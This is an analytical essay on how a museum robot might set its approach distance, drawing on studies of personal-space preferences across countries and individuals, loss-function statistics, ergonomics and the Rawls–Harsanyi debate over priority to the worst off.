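Sorokowska and colleagues' article doesn't report how much of the variance lies between its 42 countries, but its numbers allow a rough estimate. If the national averages follow a bell curve, their 60 cm range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 14 cm. The spread within countries can be inferred from how precisely the survey measured the effect of age, because that measurement becomes less precise the more people differ for other reasons. The precision achieved implies a standard deviation of roughly 40 cm within countries. The share of variance between countries is then 14² / (14²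 + 40²), or about 11%. This could easily be off by several percentage points, but only a very large error would make nationality the main source of variation.

With the same 40 cm, the calculation for two random people can be repeated for other groups.

| People compared | Difference in average distance from a stranger | How often the order reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men, 42 countries | 4 cm | 47% |
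| Japanese and German students | 24 cm | 29% |
| Romanians and Argentinians | 61 cm | 14% |

A figure of 50% would mean that knowing someone's group doesn't help predict the distance they prefer, and the figure for sex is close to that. Even when people from the two countries at opposite ends of the survey are paired, the person from the country with the larger average distance prefers the smaller distance in about one pair in seven. Whether a designer should act on nationality also depends on how much harm it does to be wrong about someone.

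The reason the Japanese students stood farther back is also unclear. Sicorello and colleagues suspected eye contact, which many Germans regard as polite and many Japanese do not. But the gap did not shrink when the pictured person looked slightly downwards, as it should have if being looked at made the Japanese students uncomfortable. With 82 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The difference in how the instructions were worded could still explain part of the gap.

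### A ranking that reversed on a screen

*Cultural and relational factors in interpersonal distance regulation* tested 305 students in Madrid, Trento and Nagasaki and found that the Japanese accepted the closest distances. The students watched six figures (a robot, a boy, a girl, a man, a woman and an elderly woman) approach on a laptop and pressed the space bar when a figure seemed "too close". The remaining distance averaged 8.42 units for the Spaniards, 7.72 for the Italians and 7.34 for the Japanese. These are screen units, with a starting distance of 10.36, and nobody has converted them into centimetres.

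This reversal is about as strong as the German–Japanese difference. By the same calculation, a random Japanese student would stop the figure farther away than a random Spanish student about 28% of the time. Country also accounted for a similar share of the variation, about 10%, based on the published averages and standard deviations.

The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because one compares Japan with Germany and the other compares Japan with Spain and Italy. Spaniards could want more room than Japanese people, and Japanese people more than Germans, in every setting. But Spaniards would then want the most room of the three, the opposite of what Hall's division predicts. The survey of 42 countries cannot settle the matter because it did not include Japan.

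The two tasks also measured different things. Sicorello and colleagues asked for the most appropriate distance, while the students at the laptops marked the point where a figure came too close. A person can want a long distance for ordinary conversation but tolerate a much shorter one, as someone who commutes on crowded trains might well do.

Iandolo and colleagues, who ran the laptop experiment, suggest a third explanation. The norms of real encounters may not apply to a flat figure, because it cannot touch anyone or expect anything in return. This may be part of the answer, but the use of a screen cannot be all of it. Sicorello and colleagues describe a study in which Hasler and Friedman (2012) found that pairs of East Asians kept more distance than pairs of Europeans in a virtual environment. Most of those East Asians were Chinese, however, and their avatars were talking to each other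 instead of walking towards a motionless viewer.

The laptop results also have weaknesses. Of the Japanese students, 70% were men, while 69% of the Italians were women. The students also stopped the figures early. The Spaniards let them cover only about a fifth of the path and the Japanese less than a third, so part of the difference could come from how soon people felt they should press the key.

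Whichever explanation is right, the claim that Japanese people stand farther apart doesn't hold in every situation. It may hold when a stranger asks for directions in a corridor but not when the stranger is a figure on a screen. These studies don't show which of the two rankings would apply to a museum robot, which is physically present but is not a person.

### Differences among people from the same country

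Nationality explains little of the variation in preferred distance, but preferences also vary with personality. Jarrett notes that people with more social anxiety tend to prefer greater distances. Layden, Cacioppo and Cacioppo report in *Loneliness Predicts a Preference for Larger Interpersonal Distance within Intimate Space* that lonelier people also tend to prefer greater distances at close range. This is perhaps surprising, since one might expect lonely people to want others nearer.

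These are group tendencies, so no one can use them to predict what a particular anxious or lonely visitor will want. It is also unclear what causes what. Anxiety may make people keep their distance, but people who keep their distance may also have fewer of the encounters that would make them less anxious.

In the experiment on Spain, Italy and Japan, a personality questionnaire explained little of the variation in comfortable distance. Students who scored higher on avoidance, a tendency to keep emotionally independent of others, let the figures come slightly closer. The correlation was only −.17, or about 3% of the variation, and it disappeared once the analysis adjusted for country and sex. Anxiety about close relationships, which is different from social anxiety, had no detectable connection with distance. Sharing a bed or bath with one's parents in childhood also had no detectable connection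 after adjusting for country.

In autism, the more important difference may be how much a person's preferred distance changes. McCall describes findings that autistic people may have unusually rigid preferences over time and across situations. Other people typically want less room as somebody becomes familiar, or when the setting makes closeness normal. A robot that comes closer as visitors return would therefore suit most of them, but if an autistic visitor's preferred distance stays the same, the robot could be right at the first meeting and too close at the fifth. An average taken on one occasion would not reveal this. McCall adds that behaviour varies widely among autistic people, so a diagnosis is no substitute for information about the individual.

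In rare cases, a person can be very far from the average. *Personal Space Regulation by the Human Amygdala* (Kennedy, Gläscher and colleagues, 2009) describes a woman with complete damage to the amygdala who seemed to lack any sense of personal space. The amygdala plays a central role in fear, and in healthy volunteers it became active when another person was close. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that the amygdala triggers the strong feelings that normally follow an intrusion. If so, the woman's discomfort curve would barely rise even when a robot stood very close.

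This one patient's case suggests that discomfort at close range depends partly on a particular biological mechanism as well as on learned manners. Differences in that mechanism could contribute to the variation within a single country, where everybody has grown up with roughly the same rules. But a single case is not enough to explain why one healthy person wants 90 cm and another 150 cm, and people who like to stand close do not necessarily have an unusual amygdala.

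Age, sex, nationality and the personality measures in these studies together leave most of the variation between individuals unexplained, even though people keep their place in the rank order when researchers test them again. A visitor's comfortable distance is therefore stable, but the museum robot can tell almost nothing about it from what is visible across the hall.

The distance people keep depends partly on the appearance of the person approaching. In the experiment in Taiwan, 200 students kept more distance from a man than from a woman, and more from someone without a face mask than from someone with one. The sessions took place between May and July 2022, when being near someone without a mask could carry a risk of infection, so the effect of masks may be specific to that period. Distances can also vary with prejudice against the person approaching, which raises the separate question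 of whether to respect distances based on prejudice.

### Distances during and after the pandemic

The pandemic increased preferred distances by about as much as the difference between the countries with the shortest and longest preferences. In *COVID-19 and social distancing*, Croy, Heller and colleagues compared two international surveys, one from two years before the pandemic and one from May and June 2021, with nearly 14,000 responses in total. Preferred distances were 54% longer in the second survey. They increased in every country and for every type of relationship, and increased more among people who considered themselves vulnerable to disease.

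For someone who had wanted 100 cm, a rise of 54% means an extra 54 cm, nearly as much as the gap of about 60 cm between the averages for Argentina and Romania, which were at opposite ends of the earlier survey. In the running example, the same percentage would raise the mean from 123 to 189 cm. Only about 3% of the example's population would have wanted that much distance or more before the rise. This is only an illustration, because the 54% covers friends and acquaintances as well as strangers.

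Infection rates were falling during the second survey, so the increase had outlasted the most frightening months. It also appeared outside questionnaires. Holt and colleagues, whose Boston measurements appeared in the previous section, found that personal space had increased with both real and virtual people.

Still, some of the 54% increase may reflect a learned rule. By June 2020, nearly every government had recommended keeping apart, and Chai and colleagues found specific recommended distances for 185 countries, almost always between 1 and 2 m. After a year of floor markings and announcements, a person asked about a comfortable distance could easily have given the official one. People in the second survey also reported touching others more often than before the pandemic, which is odd if they really wanted everyone about 50% farther away.

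The experiment in Taiwan is weak evidence that long distances persisted into 2022. Taiwanese students stopped their on-screen figure about 171 cm from a stranger, and students from Southeast Asia about 174 cm. Chen and colleagues compare this with the 110 to 115 cm that Indonesians and people in Hong Kong had given in the survey of 42 countries, and attribute the difference of about 60 cm to the pandemic.

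That comparison involves different people, mostly from different places, and a different task. Chen and colleagues also first showed every participant a two-minute video about the pandemic to help them recall it. They ran the study while infections in Taiwan were at their peak, so it provides little evidence about what happens once a threat has passed.

It is unclear whether distances have since returned to their earlier level, because neither Croy and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues followed people beyond the pandemic. *Perception of interpersonal distance and social distancing before and during COVID-19 pandemic* (2024) links the change in behaviour to people's sense of risk, which is consistent with the larger increase among people who felt vulnerable. If fear of infection lengthened the distances, they should have shortened again as the fear faded.

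Chai and colleagues consider the opposite possibility, that months of practice changed people's habits. They suggest testing this by comparing countries that recommended 2 m with countries that recommended 1 m. If habit matters, the distance people keep should have increased more in the countries that recommended 2 m.

The students behind the running example and the people who marked the paper scale in 2013 all took part before the pandemic. If habits did change, both sets of distances are now too short. Adding 54% would be a poor correction, because that figure comes from a time when official distancing was still fresh in people's minds.

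## Setting one distance for everyone

The simplest rule for the museum robot is to stop at the same distance from everybody. A designer who adopts this rule will probably use the average of people's preferred distances, but several numbers could count as the average. Each is the best choice under a different assumption about how much harm an error does.

### Three answers for five visitors

The five visitors in the first section wanted the robot to stop at 70, 90, 100, 120 and 170 cm. The table compares three possible distances. Absolute error is the number of centimetres between a distance and the one a visitor wanted, and squared error is that number squared. The last column uses the Mainz slopes of 1.35 points for each centimetre too close and 0.46 for each centimetre too far.

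| Robot stops at | Total squared error | Total absolute error | Total discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cm (median) | 6,300 | 130 | 139.9 |
| 110 cm (mean) | 5,800 | 140 | 126.7 |
| 120 cm | 6,300 | 150 | 113.5 |

Each of the three distances is the best in one column. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives the general results behind this. The mean minimises squared error, so it is right if an error of 40 cm does four times as much harm as one of 20 cm. The median minimises absolute error, so it is right if an error of 40 cm does twice as much harm and the direction makes no difference. Neither fits the Mainz slopes, under which an error of 40 cm does twice as much harm as one of 20 cm but the direction matters.

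The designer should choose a measure of harm before comparing distances, because a good distance can look bad when it is judged by a different measure from the one used to choose it. Gneiting simulated forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew how the price was generated and always predicted its true mean, while a pessimist predicted 0.05 every day. The first forecaster did better on squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist did slightly better on absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). A designer who sets the robot to the mean distance and then judges it by its average absolute error in centimetres makes the same mistake.

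### The newsvendor's formula

The best distance in the last column follows from a short argument used in the newsvendor problem. A newsvendor has to order papers before knowing how many customers will come, and loses a sale for each paper they are short or wastes each paper left over.

Let *F(d)* be the share of visitors who want the robot at distance *d* or closer. Now move the robot back by one centimetre. The visitors who want it farther away, a share of 1 − *F(d)*, each become 1.35 points more comfortable. The rest each become 0.46 points less comfortable. Moving back reduces total discomfort as long as

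1.35 × (1 − *F(d)*) > 0.46 × *F(d)*

and the best distance is where the two sides are equal:

*F(d)* = 1.35 / (1.35 + 0.46) = 0.746

The robot should therefore stop at about the 75th percentile of preferred distances. *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012) gives the same formula for how much stock to order, replacing 1.35 with the cost of each unit of unmet demand and 0.46 with the cost of each leftover unit.

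The derivation doesn't assume a bell curve, and only the ratio of the slopes matters. If all the Mainz students had exaggerated their discomfort twofold, the answer would be the same. Like the median, the percentile doesn't depend on how extreme the largest preferences are. If the visitor who wants 170 cm wanted 270 cm instead, 120 cm would still cause the least discomfort.

The discomfort curve may not be straight, since 10 cm may matter more at close range than at two metres. Gneiting's results imply that the same percentile is still best if discomfort follows a stretched scale, such as the logarithm of distance, as long as the ratio between the discomfort of being too close and too far is the same on that scale.

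### What the percentile gains in the running example

If the robot stops at the running example's mean of 122.8 cm, it is on average 13.5 cm too close and 13.5 cm too far, with both averages taken over all visitors and each visitor's other error counted as zero. The average discomfort is 13.5 × 1.35 + 13.5 × 0.46, or about 24.5 points per encounter.

The 75th percentile is about 145 cm. At that distance the average intrusion falls to 5.2 cm and the average extrusion rises to 27.6 cm. The average error is larger than before, but the average discomfort is about 19.7 points, a fifth less than at the mean.

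Discomfort falls from 64 points to 33 for a visitor who wants 170 cm, but rises from 15 to 25 for a visitor who wants 90 cm. About three quarters of visitors would now like the robot to be closer. Even if total discomfort is smaller, it may still be unfair to make them less comfortable for the sake of the others.

The answer depends heavily on the ratio of the slopes.

| Discomfort per cm too close, relative to too far | Best percentile | Best distance |
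|---|---|---|
| equal | 50th | 123 cm |
| 2 times | 67th | 137 cm |
| 2.9 times (Mainz) | 75th | 145 cm |
| 5 times | 83rd | 156 cm |
| 10 times | 91st | 168 cm |

With equal slopes, the best distance is the median, which is the same as the mean in a bell curve. If both slopes are really 0.905, the average of the two Mainz figures, a robot at 145 cm would cause 29.6 points of discomfort on average, compared with 24.5 for a robot at 123 cm. Wrongly assuming that the slopes differ therefore adds about 5 points of discomfort, roughly the same as wrongly assuming that they are equal.

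The statistical uncertainty in the Mainz slopes matters much less. Even at the least favourable ends of their 95% intervals, the best distance stays between 142 and 148 cm. A more serious problem arises if visitors don't mind a distant robot at all. The second slope is then zero and the formula gives no finite distance, because moving farther back always helps. That result is reasonable for a visitor who wants nothing from the robot, since the robot shouldn't approach that visitor at all.

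A designer who has the right slopes doesn't need to set the distance very precisely. At 135 or 155 cm, average discomfort is less than one point above the minimum, although individual visitors notice the difference.

### Two clusters with nobody in between

Suppose instead that half of the visitors want 80 cm and half want 160 cm. The mean is 120 cm, which nobody wants, and it causes 36 points of discomfort on average. The formula gives 160 cm, which lowers the average to 18 points, but the visitors who want 80 cm bear all of the discomfort, at 37 points each.

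The result is also unstable. The best distance is 160 cm if at least a little over 25% of the visitors want it, and 80 cm otherwise, so a few more or fewer people in the designer's sample could move the robot by 80 cm. The mean changes smoothly as the shares change, but it stays in the gap between the two distances, where it suits nobody.

A designer might only want to choose a distance within, say, 15 cm of as many people's preferences as possible. Gneiting's treatment of tolerances implies that the best choice is the middle of the 30 cm band containing the most people. If preferences form two clusters, the designer would serve the larger one and ignore the other.

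Real preferences for robots may be uneven in this way. In *Close Encounters*, Walters, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2005) let groups of children gather around a stationary robot and recorded where 131 of them stood. The girls' mean distance was 1.74 m and their median was 1.75 m. The boys' mean was 1.72 m but their median was only 1.25 m, because boys tended to stand either closer or farther away than girls did. The distance for an average boy therefore differs by almost half a metre depending on which average is used. However, some boys may have stood at the back only because the front was full, and the researchers recorded distances only to the nearest half metre.

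They also tested 28 adults one at a time. About 40% walked to within 0.5 m of the robot, while about 10% were uncomfortable letting it come closer than 1.2 m. That 10% is about three people, too few to show a separate cluster. When the robot approached them instead, about 40% let it come to 0.5 m, where its safety system stopped it. Some of them might have let it come closer, so an average of these stopping distances could be too high.

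### The wrong sample and the wrong weights

The adults in that experiment all came from a university, and about half worked or studied in departments related to robotics or technology. People who spend their days around machines may let a robot come closer than museum visitors would. A percentile that is accurate for this sample could therefore be wrong for museum visitors.

In the running example, a designer would have set the robot to about 130 cm after testing only the German students, or about 156 cm after testing only the Japanese students. If a robot set to about 130 cm then served people like the Kyoto students, their average discomfort would be 26 points instead of 19.

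Even a sample that includes everyone needs weights. Suppose a company sells one model of robot in Germany and Japan, and nine out of ten encounters are in Germany. If people in each country resemble the students tested there, at least three choices of distance are defensible.

| What counts equally | Share of weight for Germany and Japan | Best distance |
|---|---|---|
| every encounter | 90% and 10% | 132 cm |
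| each country | 50% and 50% | 144 cm |
| every inhabitant | about 40% and 60% | 147 cm |

Gneiting proves that giving some cases more weight is equivalent to changing the population. The designer still uses the 75th percentile, but of a population in which the people given more weight make up a larger share.

Weighting by encounter fits the aim of minimising discomfort, since discomfort arises in encounters, but it can give a few people a great deal of influence. If the museum robot approaches each of 20 attendants ten times a day and each of 200 visitors once, the attendants are 9% of the people but take part in half of the encounters. Weighting by country makes sense if the aim is to respect each country's conventions equally, but it gives a person in a small country more influence than a person in a large one. Keeping the sample's own weights is the hardest choice to defend. In an unadjusted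 pooled average of the 42-country survey, Croatia would count more than ten times as much as Romania because the researchers recruited more people in Croatia.

People may also deserve different weights because the same intrusion bothers some more than others. If those who want the most space also feel each centimetre of intrusion more strongly, the best distance is more than 145 cm. The average slopes can't show whether they do.

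### Daniels's average man

Besides distance, the robot has settings for speed, volume and direction of approach, and a designer could set each to suit the average person. The best-known warning against doing this comes from the US Air Force.

In *The "Average Man"?*, a technical note from the Aero Medical Laboratory, Daniels (1952) warned engineers against designing for average dimensions. He used body measurements of 4,063 Air Force flying personnel from a 1950 survey, chose ten that were useful for designing clothing, and asked how many men were roughly average on all of them.

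Daniels defined "approximately average" as within 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, which covers about the middle 25 to 30% of men on a single measurement. He meant this to be generous, since for most measurements the range is at least a full clothing size. For height, it ran from about 174 to 178 cm after rounding. He then applied the measurements one at a time, keeping only the men who had been average on all of them so far.

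| Measurement added | Men still average on everything |
|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 302 |
| Sleeve length | 143 |
| Crotch height | 73 |
| Vertical trunk circumference | 28 |
| Hip circumference | 12 |
| Neck circumference | 6 |
| Waist circumference | 3 |
| Thigh circumference | 2 |
| Crotch length | 0 |

Daniels also looked at 100 measurements of one of the last two men, who was among the most average men in the Air Force. Only 62 fell within the middle 40% of the population, while 29 were below that range and 9 were above it.

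The numbers fall so quickly because each step keeps only a fraction of the men left by the step before. If the ten measurements had been unrelated, about 6 men would have remained after five steps and almost certainly none after ten. In fact 28 remained after five, because a man who is average in one respect is more likely to be average in others, but there were still none left after ten.

The result has held up fairly well. Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design*, repeated the test with a slightly wider band of 0.35 standard deviations. Three of 6,068 American military personnel, all of them men, were average on all ten measurements, and none of 2,391 civilians were. Women made up about a third of the military sample, but none were still in the average group after the sixth measurement, because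 the pooled averages were closer to men's measurements. The paper calculates that 387 million people worldwide could be average in this sense, but the military share of 0.049% would give only about 3.9 million.

Popular accounts add much to the story. Rose (2016), in *What Do We Lose by Measuring Average in Education*, credits Daniels with the "radical idea" of adjustable cockpits. But Daniels's note does not propose them, and fighter aircraft already had adjustable seats during the Second World War. *Lt Gilbert S Daniels and the Myth of Averages* repeats the claim that no pilot was within 15% of the average on all ten measurements, which can't be right. A man within 15% of the average height could be anywhere from 149 to 202 cm tall, and Daniels's own means and standard deviations imply that at least about three quarters of the men were within 15% on all ten.

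By Daniels's test, about 24% of people in the running example are near average on distance alone, meaning that they want a distance within 0.3 standard deviations, or 10 cm, of the mean. But if the robot has five settings and preferences for them are unrelated, only about one person in 1,400 is that close to average on all five. Preferences probably correlate, since someone who wants more space may also want a slower approach, so the true share should be higher.

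Still, a jacket can be wearable for someone outside the band on one measurement, and a robot 15 cm too far away is only slightly uncomfortable. Daniels showed that almost nobody gets a close fit on everything, but not that another fixed design would fit people better than the average does. When errors in both directions are equally bad, there may be no better fixed design.

When an error in one direction does more harm than an error in the other, Daniels's note offers a better method. A doorway built for the average height would make nearly half of the men stoop. Daniels suggested using the height that 95% of them don't exceed, 6 feet 1 inch (185 cm). By the newsvendor formula, this is the best height if a centimetre too low does 19 times as much harm as a centimetre too high. But limits that each suit 95% of people on ten unrelated dimensions together exclude about 40% of them. Moroney and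 Smith (1972) studied this loss of users for the US Navy in *Empirical Reduction in Potential User Population*.

### The case for treating everyone alike

A single distance is predictable. Someone who knows where the robot will stop can prepare for it, and a visitor who wants it closer can step forward. Predictability is even more useful in a public rule, because people can remember one number and see whether others are keeping to it. But it helps only people who have met the robot before or have read about it, so it matters much more to the attendants than to a tourist who meets the robot once. Stepping forward or back also requires room, which someone in a queue or against a wall may not have.

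A second argument for a single distance is that it treats people equally. However, the same distance is not equally comfortable for everyone. At 145 cm, the robot would be too close for about 37% of people like the Japanese students and 11% of people like the German ones, so the Japanese visitors could reasonably complain that the rule suits them less well. The rule still treats people equally in a narrower but important sense, since the robot does not guess anybody's nationality or treat visitors differently because of how they look.

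The strongest practical reason to set one distance for everyone is that the robot needs no personal data. It doesn't have to recognise returning visitors or store what they prefer. The designer does need data about the population, but the data can be anonymous. The sample can also be modest, although making it representative is harder than making it large enough. With a representative sample of 82 people, the estimate of the 75th percentile would be uncertain by about 10 cm in either direction, and an error of that size adds less than one point of average discomfort.

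None of these reasons supports any particular distance. They would apply equally to a robot that always stopped at 50 cm, so they can't justify a badly chosen distance.

### Noticing that the rule is failing

The museum can also check the robot's distance against the newsvendor formula by asking visitors after an encounter whether they would have liked it closer or farther away. If the robot is at the 75th percentile of preferred distances, about three quarters should say closer and one quarter farther. With 200 answers, the result is accurate to about 6 percentage points, or roughly 6 cm. Visitors who say the distance was fine can be split equally between the two answers, though many such replies would make the result less precise.

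When people ask the robot to come closer three times as often as they ask it to back off, moving it forward until the requests balance would bring it back to the median and increase total discomfort. A designer who doesn't expect this split could easily misread it as evidence that the robot is too far away.

Watching whether people step back or forward is easier than asking them, but it is biased in the opposite direction. Welsch and colleagues predict that people are more likely to step back from someone who is too close than to step towards someone who is too far away by the same amount. Counting steps with a camera would therefore make the robot seem closer, relative to the distance people want, than it is. Both methods miss visitors who walk away before the robot speaks, some of whom may have left because it came too close.

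The museum should repeat the survey, since preferred distances change. If they rose by 54% again, as they did during the pandemic, about 80% of visitors would want a robot to stay more than 145 cm away.

The split can be right even when a single distance is a poor rule. Two clusters could produce it, as could a population in which one group is nearly always crowded. The museum should therefore also ask visitors how uncomfortable they were, and compare answers across different kinds of visitors. If three quarters want the robot closer but average discomfort is still around 20 points, the distance is about right for these slopes, and no other single distance would reduce the remaining discomfort, because it comes from the differences between people.

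## Setting a cautious distance to protect the most sensitive

In the running example, a distance of 145 cm minimises total discomfort, but the robot is still too close for about a quarter of visitors. Someone who wants 202 cm would suffer 76 points of discomfort. A designer who finds that unacceptable can choose a more cautious default, but two different rules could both be called worst-case design, and the distances they give differ by 40 cm.

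Under a no-intrusion rule, the robot stands far enough back to intrude on nobody, or on at most 1% of people. The minimax rule minimizes the worst-off person's discomfort, including discomfort from the robot standing too far away.

### Deriving the minimax distance

For the five visitors who want 70, 90, 100, 120 and 170 cm, the no-intrusion distance is 170 cm. The minimax distance takes a short calculation.

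Let *L* be the smallest preferred distance and *H* the largest. Wherever the robot stops between them, the worst-off visitor is one of these two, because everybody else's preference lies nearer to the robot's position on the same side. Each centimetre the robot moves back spares the visitor at *H* 1.35 points and costs the visitor at *L* 0.46 points. The larger of their two discomforts is therefore smallest where they are equal:

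1.35 × (*H* − *d*) = 0.46 × (*d* − *L*)

*d* = (1.35 × *H* + 0.46 × *L*) / 1.81

This point is 74.6% of the way from *L* to *H*. The newsvendor formula gave the same fraction, but there it counted people, and here it measures centimetres between the two extremes. For the five visitors the answer is about 145 cm, where the visitors at both ends have 34 points of discomfort. (The match with the 145 cm of the running example is a coincidence.)

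A bell curve has no largest or smallest value, so the designer has to decide whom to leave out. Leaving out 1% at each end of the running example gives a range from 44 to 202 cm.

| Rule | Distance | Average discomfort | Visitor who wants 44 cm | Visitor who wants 202 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 123 cm | 24.5 | 36 | 106 |
| Least total discomfort | 145 cm | 19.7 | 47 | 76 |
| Minimax | 162 cm | 21.7 | 54 | 54 |
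| No intrusion on 99% | 202 cm | 36.5 | 73 | 0 |

(The 106 points are above the scale's maximum of 100, because the straight line continues past the end of the Mainz data.)

The no-intrusion distance works badly here. Average discomfort is one and a half times what it is at the mean, and 99% of visitors would like the robot to come closer. It also helps the worst-off visitor only slightly. At this distance, the visitor who wants 44 cm has 73 points of discomfort, almost as many as the visitor who wants 202 cm had at 145 cm.

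The minimax distance averages only 2 points more than the best single distance, and nobody in the central 98% has more than 54 points. Both its average and its maximum are lower than those of the mean distance. This advantage depends on the slopes being unequal, since with equal slopes the minimax distance would be the mean.

The no-intrusion rule does have one technical advantage over the minimax rule, since it doesn't require different people's discomfort ratings to be comparable. The two rules coincide when nobody minds a distant robot, because the slope of 0.46 then falls to zero and the formula gives *d* = *H*. So a robot that is only driving past people who want nothing from it should avoid intruding on anyone, if there is room.

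### A distance that grows with the sample

A designer might apply the no-intrusion rule by measuring some people and using the largest distance that any of them wants. The result depends on how many people the designer measures. The table shows the average result if preferences follow the running example's bell curve.

| People measured | Largest preferred distance | Minimax distance |
|---|---|---|
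| 10 | 175 cm | 149 cm |
| 100 | 208 cm | 165 cm |
| 1,000 | 233 cm | 177 cm |

With 10,000 people, the largest preference would be about 253 cm. This maximum keeps increasing with sample size because larger samples include more people with unusually large preferences, whereas most estimates stabilize as data accumulate. If one team measured 10 people and another measured 1,000 from the same population, the distances they set for their robots would differ by almost 60 cm. The minimax distance also increases with sample size, about half as fast.

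A single odd measurement can have the same effect. The running example draws on students who chose distances of up to 270 cm on individual trials. A robot that always stopped at 270 cm would cause about 68 points of discomfort on average, nearly three times as much as one that stopped at the mean distance.

Using a percentile stops the drift, since the 99th percentile stays at 202 cm however many people the designer measures. But in a sample of 82, fewer than one person should lie beyond it, so the 202 cm figure depends almost entirely on the assumed bell curve. The choice of percentile is also arbitrary. Protecting the central 90% of people gives a minimax distance of 150 cm, and protecting the central 99.8% gives 174 cm. In a museum with 1,000 visitors a day, about ten, the most sensitive of all, would want more than 202 cm.

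### Doorways and car seats

The no-intrusion rule probably appeals to designers because it works well elsewhere. Ergonomists, who fit equipment to people's bodies, commonly choose among designing for an extreme user, an adjustable range, and the average user.

Designing for an extreme suits problems in which an error in one direction does very little harm. For example, Daniels recommended a doorway high enough for 95% of men, and a short man loses nothing by walking through a tall door. Similarly, an emergency handle that the weakest user can pull also works for the strongest.

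A car seat is different because a driver can sit too far from the pedals as well as too close, so ergonomists prefer an adjustable range, often from the 5th to the 95th percentile. They design for the average mainly when adjustment is impractical and a poor fit does little harm, as with a shop counter that each customer uses for a minute.

Comfortable distance is more like the driver's seat than the doorway, at least for visitors who want directions. A robot's distance is also easy to adjust, and in the running example a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile would be 67 to 179 cm. But a visitor can't adjust the robot before its first approach, as a driver can adjust the seat before setting off.

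### Priority to the worst off

The calculations show what caution costs, but a designer may still think that the most sensitive people have a special claim. The best-known argument of this kind comes from the philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, but the argument can be adapted to a robot:

1. A fair distance is one that visitors would agree to without knowing how much space they themselves want.
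2. People choosing in such ignorance should judge each distance by the worst that could happen to them.
3. The worst that could happen is to be the visitor whom that distance makes most uncomfortable.
4. The fair distance is therefore the one that makes this visitor's discomfort as small as possible.

This supports the minimax rule and not the no-intrusion rule, because the worst-off visitor may be someone who wants the robot closer.

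In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist John Harsanyi (1975) argued against the second premise. (Maximin is the same rule expressed in terms of welfare instead of discomfort.) In his example, a New Yorker can take a tedious, badly paid job at home or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. Because the plane might crash, someone who looks only at the worst outcome must take the bad job, however unlikely a crash is, and by the same reasoning could never cross a street.

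Harsanyi also objected to giving the worst off absolute priority when everyone's situation is known. Suppose a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer. Rawls's principle would give the drug to the patient with cancer, who is worse off, even though it would prolong that patient's life by only a few months and would restore the other to health.

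When the robot moves from 145 to 162 cm, discomfort rises by about 7.5 points for each of three quarters of the visitors and falls by about 22 points for each of the one in eight who want more than 162 cm. Giving priority to the most sensitive seems reasonable in this case. But if the rule must also protect a single visitor who wants 300 cm, the minimax distance increases to 235 cm and average discomfort rises to about 52 points. This illustrates Harsanyi's objection that one very unusual person determines what happens to everyone.

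Harsanyi conceded that maximin gives sensible answers when it nearly agrees with maximising average welfare. The two nearly agree in the running example, with 21.7 points against 19.7, but only because the designer left out the most extreme 2% of people. This cut-off keeps the minimax distance reasonable, but Rawls's argument gives no reason for having one.

The dispute is partly about values, so no calculation can settle it. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi started from different moral ideals. Rawls excluded probabilities to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi gave everyone an equal chance of being anyone, which expresses an ideal of impersonality. Lara Buchak defends a position in between, a form of utilitarianism that gives people's interests more weight the worse off they are relative to others. Weithman, in *Avoiding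 risks behind the veil of ignorance*, replies that her defence still relies on a version of Harsanyi's equal-chance assumption, which Weithman considers untenable.

A designer can give the worst off more weight without giving them absolute priority, for example by minimising squared discomfort, so that a visitor with 40 points of discomfort counts four times as much as one with 20. The best distance is then about 151 cm, only 6 cm farther back than the distance that minimises total discomfort. This rule is easier to defend than the minimax rule, because a single extreme visitor in a large crowd hardly changes the distance.

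### Intrusion as a wrong

Someone could object that all these sums treat intrusion and extrusion as the same kind of thing. On this view, people have authority over the space next to their bodies, and anyone who enters it without permission wrongs them. Nobody has a similar right to have a robot come near. If small benefits to many people can't justify wronging one, the discomfort of visitors who want the robot closer shouldn't count against the person the robot crowds. This argument, unlike Rawls's, supports the no-intrusion rule.

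The argument for a right to personal space is weakest on how much space it would protect. Someone who wants 202 cm on every side would have a right to almost 13 square metres of public floor, and nearly every stranger in a queue would be violating it. People could also enlarge their rights by becoming more sensitive. A defender can answer that the right covers only touching and deliberate crowding. That is much more plausible, but it justifies a minimum of about arm's length, not two metres.

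Drawing on Kant, Rawls made the related claim that sacrificing one person's interests to a greater total treats that person merely as a means. Harsanyi replied that the phrase naturally refers to using someone's body or abilities for other people's purposes. He added that always putting one person's minor need above another's important one would also treat the second person as a means. Groping someone is clearly a wrong of this kind, but it is hard to see a robot's 20 cm misjudgment of a visitor's preference as one, because the robot isn't using the visitor for anything.

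Another problem with an absolute ban on intrusion is that, whatever distance the robot keeps, some visitor might want more. A robot that must not risk intruding could therefore never approach anyone and could only wait for visitors to come to it.

### Caution under ignorance

A designer who has not yet tested the robot doesn't know how likely people are to find a given distance too close or too far. Because being too close is worse than being too far by the same amount, it may seem right to keep the robot well back until there is evidence that a shorter distance is acceptable.

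Setting a cautious distance is a small version of the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argues that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a rule against taking risks forbids all of them. For example, a robot that stays two metres away in a noisy hall may fail to help a visitor who is hard of hearing.

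Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. A museum could easily overlook the risk of keeping its robot too far away, since visitors complain when a robot crowds them but wander off when they can't hear it. But Sunstein accepts that even a small chance of disaster can be worth guarding against. This justifies a generous margin to avoid knocking over a child, which is a much more serious harm than a few moments of unease.

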